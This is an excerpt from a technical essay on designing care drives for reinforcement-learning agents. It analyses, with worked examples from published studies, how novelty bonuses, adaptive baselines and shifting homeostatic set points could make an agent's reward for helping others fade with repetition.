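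This decline isn't habituation in the strict sense, because the count never goes down and so the reward doesn't recover after a rest. A related rule for choosing among options, the upper confidence bound, does allow some recovery. It adds $\sqrt{2\log t/n}$ to an option's estimated reward, where $t$ is the total number of choices so far and $n$ is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. An option that the agent leaves alone therefore slowly becomes attractive again. If the agent has tried an option 100 times, the bonus is 0.37 at the thousandth choice and, without further tries, 0.53 at the millionth. With recovery this slow, an agent that used the rule to choose whom to help could neglect a sufferer for a long time.

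Exact counts are useless when no two situations are identical, as with camera images. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the count with a prediction task. One neural network, the target, has random weights that never change. A second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output for everything the agent observes. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs, so it is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the predictor trains on similar ones. Burda and colleagues also divided the bonus by a running estimate of its spread, which changes its scale but not which situations count as novel.

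They trained one agent on this bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and other objects in a maze of rooms. The agent found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. It also scored points by using some of the objects, but its scores weren't consistently high, because it had no incentive to repeat an interaction that had become familiar. If relieving distress were one of those interactions, the agent would do it for a while and then stop.

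Agents rewarded for both novelty and the game's points often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates once they had collected all the points they could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations may have stayed novel because the agents rarely got into them. A carer with a novelty-based drive might seek out rare kinds of suffering and leave common ones unrelieved, though this is conjecture.

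Recent novelty bonuses measure familiarity differently but still shrink as it grows. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates visit counts for language models with simulated coin flips. Each time the model reaches a given point in its reasoning, the program draws a new string of random +1s and −1s and trains a network to predict it. After one visit, the network can match the string exactly. After $n$ visits, its best prediction is the average of $n$ different strings, and the mean square of that average is about $1/n$. The bonus for a whole answer is the square root of the sum of these values over its steps.

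Other work refines random network distillation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution, so one can calculate how the bonus converges. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) keeps the leftover prediction error as the bonus but uses many random targets, and includes measures to keep the networks able to learn as the novelty signal changes.

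### New sufferers who do not count as new

A novelty bonus is stimulus-specific, like habituation, only if the network represents a new sufferer differently from earlier ones. Burda and colleagues tested their method on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, then measured its error on unseen images of that other digit. The error shrank as the mixture included more examples of the digit. This is useful for exploration, since an agent shouldn't treat every slightly different image as a discovery. In a care drive, though, a stranger's first injury can count as familiar because it resembles other people's injuries.

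Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, found an extreme case with language models. They converted each answer into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. Similarly, if a newcomer shares a cell with a thousand earlier sufferers, a care drive's bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for helping the newcomer starts at about 0.03 instead of 1.

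A finer representation helps only up to a point. If every image gets its own count, the bonus never fades, but the agent responds to a change of clothing or lighting as strongly as to a new person. The designer would need a representation that separates individuals and ignores everything else, and even then the drive to help a long-term patient would fade.

### Memories that reset

The program can instead clear its memory at the end of each episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a situation with the agent's lifelong experience, from episodic ones, which reset each episode. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two in a game where the agent has to reach a goal through rooms with walls of lava.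 The global bonus was $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ was the total number of visits to a position across all episodes. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode and 0 after that. Each episode used a map picked at random from a set whose size the researchers varied.

| Number of maps | Average reward with global bonus | Average reward with episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
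| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With many maps, the global bonus failed because a corner counted as familiar if the agent had visited the same corner of another map. The stranger's injury poses the same problem. In the game, resetting the memory largely solved the problem, but so did a better representation. When the program counted the game's text messages instead of positions, the global bonus earned 0.99 even with unlimited maps, while the episodic bonus earned 0.59.

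A care drive with an episodic memory would return to full strength at the start of each episode, much like spontaneous recovery, but it would still fade within the episode. How this affects patients depends on what the designer treats as an episode. If it is a visit to one patient, the drive starts at full strength for every patient. If it is a twelve-hour shift, people who need help in the evening are worse off than those who needed it in the morning. If the system runs for months as a single episode, the drive would not reset during that time.

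Forgetting also makes searching less efficient. In a maze of corridors with many dead ends, Henaff and colleagues' agent scored 0.96 with the global bonus and only 0.10 with the episodic one, because it needed to remember which corridors it had already tried. Multiplying the two bonuses gave more robust results across different games. But the product shrinks as the global bonus does, so a care drive of this form would fade over the agent's lifetime even though the episodic bonus resets.

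### Rewards measured against an expectation

People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want, and both habits can make them unhappy. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether these tendencies might nevertheless help an agent learn. They gave simulated agents the reward

$$f = w_1\cdot\text{Objective} + w_2\cdot\text{Expect} + w_3\cdot\text{Compare}.$$

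Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights on three reward terms, called Objective, Expect and Compare. Objective is $r$, the reward from the environment. Expect is $r - Q$, where $Q$ is the agent's value estimate for the action it took. Compare is $r - \rho$, where $\rho$ is an aspiration level that the designer chooses. The agents moved around a small grid containing food worth 1, poison worth −1 and traps that were hard to leave. The researchers judged each combination by how much $r$ the agent collected.

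When the food stayed in one place, agents with Compare alone collected 2,097 on average, against 1,447 for Expect alone and 1,322 for the ordinary reward. With an aspiration level of 0.9, every visit to an empty square earned −0.9, which drove the agent towards squares it hadn't tried. When the food moved every 1,250 steps, agents with the ordinary reward collected 840, those with Expect alone 1,483, and those with Expect and Compare together 2,846. Agents with the ordinary reward had learned such a high value for the old location that they stayed there long after the food had gone. This is a reason to give a carer some adaptation, so that it can leave a place where nobody needs help any more.

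Comparison could also backfire. In a larger grid, where the program returned the agent to the start after each meal, one agent with Compare alone learned to take three steps to food that was one step away. Each return to the empty starting area had lowered that area's value, and the longer route delayed the next return. Adding Expect prevented the problem, as did lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through. A robot that goes back to an empty corridor after every rescue might learn to delay rescues in the same way. In another test, the agent chose repeatedly among ten options of almost equal value, and comparison lowered the reward $f$ without improving the choices.

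None of these agents helped anyone, but the same arithmetic applies to a helpful act. Suppose the act earns a reward $r$ of 1, no later rewards follow, and the designer uses the signal $f = r - Q$. Because the agent learns $Q$ from the reduced reward $f$, $Q$ rises from 0 and $f$ falls from 1 until they meet at 0.5. If the program instead subtracts a separate running average of $r$ for that act, the average rises toward 1 and the signal falls toward 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the signal after $k$ repetitions is $0.9^k$.

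| Earlier repetitions | Count bonus | $r - Q$ | $r$ minus the act's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Whether the agent stops helping depends on whether and how the rewards for its other actions adapt. If the reward for every action is $r - Q$, where $Q$ is the action's learned value, all the values halve and their ranking stays the same. Helping, worth 1, settles at 0.5, and a task worth 0.7 settles at 0.35. If only the care reward adapts, helping at 0.5 loses to the task at 0.7. If each action's reward is instead measured against a running average of its own past rewards, all the adapted rewards approach zero and the agent drifts towards whatever it has done least. After 20 helpful acts, an untried action worth 0.2 offers a bigger reward than the next helpful one.

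Over many steps, $r - Q$ can fall far below 0.5, because $Q$ predicts all future rewards while $r$ covers only one step. If the agent performs the same act at every step, the signal settles at $r(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, which is about 0.01 when $r$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. There was a similar drop in a four-square version of Dubey and colleagues' grid, where an agent with Expect and Compare received 1.05 on its first visit to the food and almost nothing on later ones. The agent still stayed at the food, because it valued the neighbouring square even less.

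A baseline that all actions share, such as GRPO's group mean, is much safer, because it leaves the differences between their rewards unchanged. Dubey and colleagues' aspiration level works the same way, as long as the agent can't change the length of an episode. The detour to the food arose during learning, when the subtraction had lowered the estimated values of the squares the agent visited most by more than those of the others. In the four-square version, the agent eventually returned to the direct route.

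### Designs that reward an interest in others

Nobody seems to have proposed building care out of rewards for novelty, but some researchers do reward agents for taking an interest in one another, and parts of those rewards can fade.

Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, studied two simulated agents that move around a circle. An agent receives a buzz when it crosses a stationary object, its partner, or a "shadow" that follows the partner at a fixed distance. In one version, the agents' only reason to approach each other was a curiosity reward, which was highest when a confident prediction about the next buzz turned out wrong. Around the 200th round of training they strongly preferred contact with each other, but the preference soon disappeared. The paper's explanation is that a limited predictor can make confident mistakes about anything, even a stationary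 object.

Other rewards did, including one for copying each other's patterns of movement. Nothing in that reward's formula makes it shrink with familiarity. Another was given for a recent increase in mutual information, a measure of how closely the two agents' actions depend on each other. By that formula, a perfectly steady exchange should produce little reward, but the agents still spent more time with each other than with objects. Neither reward included the partner's welfare.

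Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others do. The reward measures how much an agent's action shifts its partner's likely next action, compared with the average over all the actions the agent could have taken. It doesn't depend on a count of encounters, and its weight rose during training. In two games where agents share a supply of apples, it raised the group's total reward. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways.

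Their formula also discourages dependable help. Suppose the partner does one thing when it gets help and something else when it doesn't. If, from what the partner can see, help comes half the time, the reward for each helpful act is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If help comes 99% of the time, the reward is 0.01 for helping and 4.6 for withholding help. An agent trained on influence alone would therefore do best by helping half the time. A large enough separate reward for the partner's welfare could outweigh this incentive.

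In other designs, the part of the reward that fades drives only exploration. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) proposes rewarding a dialogue system for working out what type of user it is talking to. Once its guess is accurate, the system can get little more of this reward. The reward for a response that suits the user comes at the end of the conversation and does not shrink with familiarity. The curiosity reward also uses potential-based shaping, which makes learning easier without changing which policy is best.

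Language-model training often keeps exploration separate in a similar way. Dai and colleagues cap their curiosity bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward and reduce its weight as training proceeds. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) go further in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* by using separate models. Their "explorer" models receive a random-network bonus for unfamiliar solutions to mathematics problems, but only when the answer is correct. The bonus's weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. A "student" model learns from a selection of the explorers' correct solutions and then trains without a novelty bonus. When Punjwani and Goldblum added the bonus directly to a single model's reward, the model did worse on tests of general knowledge.

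A care drive could follow the same plan, with a constant reward for relieving distress and a temporary bonus for finding new ways to do it. But if the bonus also made the agent look for people in need, care could weaken as the bonus faded, despite the constant reward. The agent might keep helping everyone it met but stop checking rooms where it had never found anyone, because its value estimate for those rooms would be close to zero. This is conjecture, but it suggests that such an agent needs a lasting reason to search as well as a lasting reward for helping.

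## Homeostatic care drives and shifting set points

Novelty bonuses and running averages shrink a reward because of past events. A homeostatic drive computes reward from a present need, so repetition alone does not weaken the reward. With a fixed set point, relieving the same hunger earns as much the hundredth time as the first. But if the set point drifts towards the partner's usual condition, relieving the same suffering earns less and less, and can even bring a penalty. The two experiments that have coupled one agent's drive to another's used fixed set points, but neither recorded how the response changed as the need was repeated.

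### Reward for closing a gap

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out to explain how animals learn to keep body temperature, blood sugar and similar variables within safe limits. Their theory gives formulas for the drive $D$ and for the reward $r$ that comes from reducing it:

$$D_t = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^m\Big)^{1/n}, \qquad r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1}).$$

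Here $h_i$ is an internal variable, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $m$ and $n$ control the shape of the curve. The constant $\beta$ only changes the scale and is 1 in the examples below.

The formula has an odd consequence for care. While a partner's suffering stays the same, the drive doesn't change, so the agent's reward is zero at every step, just as it would be if the partner were well. But a learning agent tries to increase its total reward, and over an unending run the discounted total is

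$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

Every drive value after the first appears twice on the left, once as the end of a step and once, discounted slightly more, as the start of the next. The two almost cancel, leaving a penalty of $1-\gamma$ times the drive. Since the agent can't change $D_0$, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the drive lowest over time. Keramati and Gutkin proved this for paths that end at the set point, and the same algebra works for infinite paths if the drive stays bounded.

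Suppose a partner's suffering contributes a drive of 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Ignoring the suffering forever yields a return of $1 - 0.01 \times 100 = 0$, ending it at once yields 1, and ending it 100 steps later yields 0.37. An agent that has already ignored it for a thousand steps would still get 1 for ending it at once and 0 for ignoring it forever, so the incentive to help has not weakened.

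Discounting is essential here. With $\gamma = 1$, the total reward is the starting drive minus the final one. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk between two fixed points, where climbs and descents cancel and the route makes no difference. A carer that didn't discount could leave someone in pain all day, relieve the pain just before the end of its shift, and lose no reward.

The factor $1-\gamma$ also affects how a designer should weigh care against other goals. A plain penalty equal to the drive at every step would rank policies in the same order as the homeostatic reward, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ the differences between them would be 100 times as large. Suppose a task gives the agent a reward of 0.02 per step for as long as it neglects its partner. The discounted total is 2, which is more than the homeostatic reward of 1 for relieving the partner but far less than the total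 plain penalty of 100 for neglect. A weight on care that suits the plain penalty may therefore be much too small for the homeostatic reward.

But the homeostatic reward doesn't give the agent an incentive to let the partner die, as a penalty for every hungry step can. Under the homeostatic rule, an agent that starts with a hungry partner and never feeds it receives no reward before the episode ends. An agent that feeds the partner whenever it becomes hungry receives 1 immediately and loses only about 0.09 over all later spells of hunger, if hunger returns with a 10% chance per step.

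### Coupling one agent's drive to another's

Yoshida and Man's coupled agents added the partner's drive to their own:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}.$$

The weight $w$ was 0.5 throughout. In the food-sharing setting, the drive is about 3.00 when energy is low and 0.05 when it is high, so a hungry agent gets a reward of 2.94 for eating and 1.47 for feeding a hungry partner. These rewards don't depend on how often the partner has been hungry before. The training program normalized advantages, but that rescales the agent's whole score and doesn't change the trade-off between its own hunger and its partner's.

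Yoshida and Man repeated the comparison in two settings with movement. The first is a row of five positions, with the partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right, so helping means picking up food, carrying it across and handing it over. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step, and a meal restores 0.1. The set point is 0, the drive is the squared distance from it, and the episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. The second setting is an open field where both agents can move. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other brings it food, and accidents occasionally reduce an agent's energy to that level.

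They trained agents 20 times under each condition. The food-sharing result held in both new settings, where only the coupled agents learned to help.

In a further experiment, each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, a crude stand-in for facial expression. The helper learned to decode its own energy from its own display, then applied the same decoding to its partner's. In the row of five positions, uncoupled helpers that observed the partner's need kept both agents alive for an average of 356 steps at best. This is roughly what complete neglect would produce, since a partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts 333 steps. Coupled helpers managed 2,147 steps if the decoded need entered only their drive, and 2,625 or 2,812 if they could also observe it.

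Coupled helpers whose decoder had random, untrained weights still kept both agents alive for an average of between 1,125 and 1,628 steps, though results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man did not expect decoding to matter so little and say that this needs further study.

### How much coupling is enough

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same contrast in a controller small enough to inspect by hand. The controller simulates possible actions, without learning, and picks the one that leads to the best internal state for itself. An agent's distress is how far its energy falls below the set point, and the helper's total distress is its own plus its partner's multiplied by the coupling weight $\lambda$.

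In a one-step task, the helper has one item of food, an energy of 0.55 and a partner at 0.20. It eats the food if $\lambda$ is below about 0.91 and passes it if $\lambda$ is higher. Without coupling, the helper ends at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19. With coupling, they end at 0.54 and 0.44, so helping leaves the helper with 0.25 less energy. In a longer task, the helper must fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it past a hazard to its partner at the other end. Coupled helpers delivered the food at step 9 of 18, while helpers that had access to the partner's energy but were not coupled to it ate the food themselves.

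Sanyal then disabled parts of the controller to see which ones the helping depended on. A sham change, which left the coupling intact, made no difference. Cutting the coupling or feeding the controller an incorrect value for the partner's energy stopped the helping in both tasks. The agent was therefore responding to its own partner's need, not just to an extra source of distress.

The negative results in both experiments follow partly from the designs, so they are less informative than the positive results and don't show that observing need can never lead to help. Sanyal points out that with $\lambda = 0$, information about the partner cannot affect the controller's score. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing setting, an agent with only its own hunger to reduce always does best by eating, whatever it can see.

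Sanyal's threshold suggests that a fading drive could change behaviour abruptly. The coupled helper in the one-step task had a weight of 0.95. If repetition reduced that by 5%, to 0.90, the helper would switch from always passing the food to always eating it. But in the corridor, under the easiest conditions, helping occurred at every positive weight that Sanyal tested, from 0.25 to 1, so a weight of 1 could fall to 0.25 and the partner would still get its meal. This is an inference from separate runs at different fixed weights, because no weight changed over time in either task.

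### Overload

Sanyal also varied metabolic load by changing how much energy living and moving used and how much a meal restored. Under low load, a weight of 0.25 was enough for the helper to rescue its partner. Under medium and high load, the helper never rescued its partner at any weight from 0 to 1, so strengthening the care drive within that range did not help. This is overload rather than habituation, because the failure appeared the first time the need arose and lowering the load restored helping without any rest.

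In that experiment, circumstances made rescue harder while the drive formula stayed the same. In other designs, the formula itself can reduce the reward for helping when many needs compete. Keramati and Gutkin chose $m$ and $n$ so that one unmet need lowers the reward for satisfying another, since a hungry animal is less interested in sex. With $m = 3$ and $n = 2$, and all needs counting equally, reducing one partner's gap from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.101 if nobody else needs anything. The reward is only 0.028 if nine other partners each have a gap of 0.5, and 0.039 if there are no other partners but the agent itself has an unmet need of 0.8.

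Animals may work in a similar way. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites evidence that mice short of energy help others less, and suggests that homeostatic theory could account for such interactions. A designer who doesn't want this effect can add up the needs without taking a root, as Yoshida and Man did. Relieving one of ten sufferers then earns as much reward as it would if the other nine were well, though all ten still compete for the agent's time and food.

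### What long survival says about repeated need

Neither study tested habituation, but Yoshida and Man's survival figures provide indirect evidence. Over 2,147 steps, the partner uses 6.4 units of energy, and it can draw at most 2 from its own reserves without leaving the permitted range. The helper must therefore have delivered at least 45 meals in a run of that length, and at least 65 in a run of 2,812 steps, so helping didn't stop after a few repetitions.

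The helping response might still have weakened over time. A helper that grew slower to respond would let its partner get hungrier between meals, but both could survive as long as the partner's energy stayed above −1. Yoshida and Man report averages over whole runs and histograms that pool all of the partner's meals, so neither would show a gradual change between the first meal and the fiftieth. The partner's need also varied from one meal to the next, whereas it would have to stay constant in the repeated-need test.

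Sanyal's episodes lasted at most 18 steps and called for only one delivery, but the equations contain one quantity that adapts. The controller keeps an estimate of its own energy, predicts its next energy by subtracting a fraction $k_h$ of the coupled distress from that estimate, and corrects the estimate when the prediction is wrong. If nothing else changed for long enough, the estimate would settle above the agent's true energy by $k_h$ times the coupled distress, so the agent would register less of its own shortage. The partner's contribution would not fall, because the simulation supplies the partner's energy directly.

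### Responses that fade with a fixed set point

Even with a fixed set point, the reward for helping changes from moment to moment. Let $D$ be the square of the partner's gap $g$, and let a helpful act close 0.1 of it. The reward is

$$g^2 - (g - 0.1)^2 = 0.2g - 0.01,$$

which is 0.09 when the gap is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.1. The agent has nine times as much reason to help a partner in serious need as one who is nearly well. At a gap of zero, the same act costs 0.01, because it pushes the partner past the set point. This decline is satiation. If the partner's gap returns to 0.5, the reward returns to 0.09 immediately, with no period of rest.

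Keramati and Gutkin used their model to separate satiation from unlearning in a 1969 experiment. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then stopped giving water for the green key and gave it for a yellow one instead. Pecking at the green key died away, while pecking at the yellow key rose and later fell. In the simulation, the agent stops responding to the green key because it learns that no water will come, and responds less to the yellow key because it is no longer thirsty. An experimenter who only counted pecks might mistake the two declines for the same process.

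Anticipation can also look like habituation. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Their body temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The animals had learned to warm themselves in advance, and the model reproduces this with a fixed set point. Similarly, an experienced carer might react to hunger less often because it has learned to bring food before its partner gets hungry. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to record how hungry the partner was and include some needs that the carer could not predict.

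### When the set point follows the sufferer

Now suppose the set point adapts, moving 1% of the way towards the partner's current state at each step. This rule is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published care drive. The partner starts 0.5 below the set point and stays in the same condition, so after $t$ steps the gap is $0.5 \times 0.99^t$. The table shows the reward the agent would get at various times for improving the partner's condition by 0.1.

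| Steps of unchanged suffering | Gap from the moving set point | Reward for the same help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.027 |
| 230 | 0.05 | 0.000 |
| 300 | 0.02 | −0.005 |

The partner is as badly off at step 300 as at step 0. With a fixed set point, the reward for helping would have stayed at 0.09. If a competing task gives a reward of 0.05, an agent with the moving set point prefers the task after about 51 steps. From about step 230, the reward for helping is negative, because an improvement of 0.1 takes the partner further above the lowered set point than it was below it. A one-sided drive, such as Sanyal's measure of distress, would avoid that penalty because energy above the set point doesn't increase the drive, but the reward would still approach zero.

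This decline meets more of the criteria for habituation than the fading of a novelty bonus does. It levels off, and it partly reverses after a rest. If the partner recovers after step 100 and stays well for another 100 steps, the set point moves most of the way back. If the partner then falls to the old level again, the same help is worth 0.067. The decline is specific to one sufferer only if the program keeps a separate set point for each person. A newcomer in the same condition would then get the full 0.09, rather than the weakened response that a shared set point would produce. But even with separate set points, meeting the newcomer would not revive the response to the original partner, so the rule doesn't produce dishabituation.

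An engineer can't distinguish this from satiation using a single reading of the reward. A reward of 0.027 could come from a partner whose gap really has narrowed to 0.18, or from one who is still 0.5 below the original set point. The engineer would also need a separate record of the partner's condition, measured against a standard that the agent doesn't adjust.

If the program calculates each drive value with the set point in force at that step, the agent also earns a reward merely for getting used to the suffering. On the first step, the drive falls from 0.25 to 0.245 although nobody has helped. With $\gamma = 0.99$, doing nothing forever earns a discounted total of 0.17, compared with 0.25 for closing the whole gap at once. Helping at the start therefore earns only 0.08 more than doing nothing, about a third of the advantage it would have with a fixed set point. An agent trained over many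 such episodes could learn to neglect its partner even on the first day, before its set point had moved. The program can avoid this by using the same set point for both drive values when it calculates a reward, but the reward for helping would still shrink as in the table.

### The comparison with cocaine

The best-developed model of a shifting set point concerns drug addiction. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) assume that cocaine raises an internal variable, probably related to dopamine activity, towards its set point. Each dose also raises the set point slightly, and abstinence slowly lowers it again, within fixed limits. The drug therefore satisfies a need temporarily but increases it with repeated use.

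This accounts for a well-known result in rats. Animals with access to cocaine for one hour a day take a low, stable amount, whereas those with six hours a day gradually take more. In the simulation, 23 hours without the drug is enough to undo the effect of one hour with it, but 18 hours is not enough to undo the effect of six. With three hours of access a day, the set point neither rises nor recovers. Once the set point had risen, it was still above its original level after five weeks of restricted access.

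The set point falls in the care example and rises in the cocaine model, but in both it follows the level the agent has been experiencing. A rat that spends hours with a high level of the drug comes to need that level, which widens the gap between its set point and its drug-free state. The gap shrinks for an agent whose partner is always suffering, because the agent comes to accept the suffering. The set point of an adaptive care drive could also rise. If the partner spent 100 steps at 0.5 above the original set point, the 1% rule would raise the set point by 0.32, and the agent would then treat an adequate condition as a serious need.

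As in the cocaine model, habituation would depend on the balance between exposure and rest. If the partner alternated rapidly between being well and 0.5 below the original set point, spending half its time in each state, the set point would settle about 0.25 below where it started. The same help would then earn a reward of 0.04 during each bad spell, and breaks of equal length would never restore the full 0.09.

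Keramati and colleagues tested two of their model's predictions. In data from 17 rats, those that began taking cocaine at lower doses reached higher maximum rates of use, as expected if set points differ between individuals. In a new experiment with 21 rats, cutting the dose partway through a session produced a brief burst of responses. This supports the idea that rats regulate their drug level around a target, but not that exposure moves the target. The explanation for rising use is still disputed. *Incentive Salience, not Psychomotor Sensitization or Tolerance, Drives Escalation of Cocaine Self-Administration* favours a rival account, in which the drug and its cues become more attractive. The cocaine model is a good example of how a moving set point would behave, but it is weaker evidence that motivation in animals works this way.

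A set point could also depend on the agent's conduct. In *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis*, another model of addiction, the set point for reward deteriorates during maladaptive behaviour and improves during healthy behaviour. In a care drive built this way, the set point might fall whenever the agent neglected someone, making further neglect more likely, and rise again when the agent helped. This is speculation, but such an agent could become reliably caring or reliably indifferent, depending on how its first few encounters went.

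### Reasons to let a set point move

The strongest reason for an adaptive set point is that people differ in what is normal for them. Suppose a carer uses a population average as its target, and one healthy person's natural level is 0.2 below it. The carer receives a reward of 0.03 each time it pushes the person towards the average, so it keeps treating someone who isn't ill. A set point that learned each person's usual level would prevent this. But a neglected person's usual level is also low, and a rule based only on past levels can't distinguish that person from the healthy one.

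A change in conditions can also make a different target better. Some physiologists use the term allostasis for regulation in which the body adjusts its targets in advance of an expected demand. Yoshida and colleagues show that an agent with a fixed set point can produce much of the same behaviour if it learns to predict events. It may let one variable get worse for a while to restore another, as when a fever helps to clear an infection. So a designer who wants a carer to prepare for trouble may not have to let its targets move.

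An agent with a fixed set point will learn to stop wasting effort on suffering it cannot relieve, because it is rewarded for reducing the drive and an attempt that changes nothing brings no reward. A fixed set point does cause a problem if the drive takes a root of the combined needs, because one person's incurable condition would then permanently lower the reward for helping everyone else. Adding the needs separately solves this without moving anyone's set point.

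Designers can also make the agent's learning rate adapt instead of its target. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) describes an agent with variables such as stress, each with a preferred level. When a variable strays from its preferred level, the agent learns faster until it has corrected the behaviour that caused the deviation. In a care drive built this way, a partner's persistent suffering would make the agent revise its methods more quickly without changing its standard for the partner's welfare.

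If the set point has to move, capping how far it moves can limit the damage, as it does in the cocaine model. If the set point can never drop more than 0.1 below its original level, a partner who is 0.5 below that level is always at least 0.4 below the current set point. The reward for helping is then at least 0.07, however long the suffering lasts.

A constant bonus for each helpful act is another safeguard. With a bonus of 0.02, help that improves the partner's condition by 0.1 would earn at least 0.01 even after the set point had fallen to the partner's level. But Keramati and Gutkin showed, in a model of overeating, that such a bonus has the same effect as raising the set point. The equivalent increase here is 0.1, so an agent whose set point had not drifted would keep helping after its partner needed no more help.

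### Separate set points for the agent and its partner

Nothing in the mathematics prevents an agent from adapting to its own circumstances while holding its partner's set point fixed. Using the squared drive, the formula would be

$$D_t = (s_t - h_{\text{self},t})^2 + w\,(s^*_{\text{partner}} - h_{\text{partner},t})^2,$$

where $s_t$ can move and $s^*_{\text{partner}}$ cannot. The existing designs don't make this separation. Yoshida and Man used the same target for both agents, and Sanyal's equations contain one set point that serves for both. This does no harm while the set point is fixed, but making it adaptive would tie the agent's view of its partner's needs to its own experience. If an agent got used to scarcity and its set point fell from 0 to −0.3, a partner at −0.5 would appear to have a gap of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The unweighted reward for the same help would drop from 0.09 to 0.03,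 even if the agent had never met the partner before.

Separate set points remove that link, but the agent's own set point can still affect how much it helps. Suppose the agent's energy is −0.2, its partner's is −0.5, both set points are 0 and $w$ is 0.5. Eating would earn the agent 0.03 and passing the food would earn 0.045, so it would pass the food. After a period of plenty, the agent's own set point might rise to 0.3. Eating would then earn 0.09 and passing the food would still earn 0.045, so the agent would keep the food even though its response to the partner's need had not weakened. A designer would therefore have to limit how far the agent's own set point can rise. With a ceiling of 0.05, eating would earn at most 0.04 in this example and the partner would still get the food.

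The partner's set point needs more protection than the agent's own. An agent that gets used to its own starvation will eventually die of it, so natural selection, or a designer who discards failed agents, can weed out bad rules for adjusting the agent's own set point. This check doesn't apply to the partner's set point unless the agent's survival depends on the partner. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect vulnerable agents in a shared world to depend on one another in this way, but carers often depend least on the people who need care.

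A fixed set point for the partner could still be revised deliberately. A doctor could change it after examining a patient, or the patient could ask for a different standard of comfort. The rule would have to exclude automatic adjustment towards the patient's recent condition, because that adjustment causes the fading. Even then, the drive depends on the agent's estimate of the patient's condition, so an agent that came to underestimate a patient's distress would help less without any change in the set point.

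## Saturated values and the end of the learning signal

A moving set point weakens care by shrinking the reward for it. A care drive can also saturate while its reward stays the same, in either of two senses. The agent may have finished learning, so that nothing surprises it and training produces no more corrections. This leaves its preference for helping intact, although training on other goals can then erode it. Or the agent's utility, the value it assigns to an outcome, may flatten as it helps more people, so that helping the thousandth person adds less than helping the first. This reduces helping mainly when helping competes with other things the agent values.

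### Prediction error after learning

In the hungry partner example, the prediction error for passing food shrank as the value estimate rose to match the reward. The agent chooses by comparing value estimates, so it still prefers to pass the food after the error has gone.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define an agent's happiness at each step as its prediction error. They distinguish happiness from pleasure, which corresponds to reward. They leave open whether an agent consciously experiences either.

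They prove that an agent with a correct value estimate has an expected happiness of zero, though single steps can still bring good or bad luck. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hungry partner turns up, that feeding it is worth 1, and that no later rewards follow. Ignoring discounting, a fully trained agent expects 0.1. The error is +0.9 if the partner turns up and −0.1 if it doesn't, so the expected error is zero. Once the partner has turned up, the agent expects the full 1, so the meal produces no further error.

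So a signal that resembles a feeling can fade with repetition while the preference stays at full strength. Preis and colleagues found a similar pattern in people, whose pain ratings held steady while their brain responses shrank, but there is no evidence that the cause was the same.

However, a prediction error of zero is not evidence of care. The theorem holds for every policy, so an agent that always neglects its partner, and correctly expects no reward, also has an error of zero. The two agents' errors differ when they depart from habit. If an agent that expects 1 from feeding its partner eats the food instead, the error is −1. Daswani and Leike prove more generally that an agent that knows the value of the best policy but follows another has an expected happiness of zero or less.

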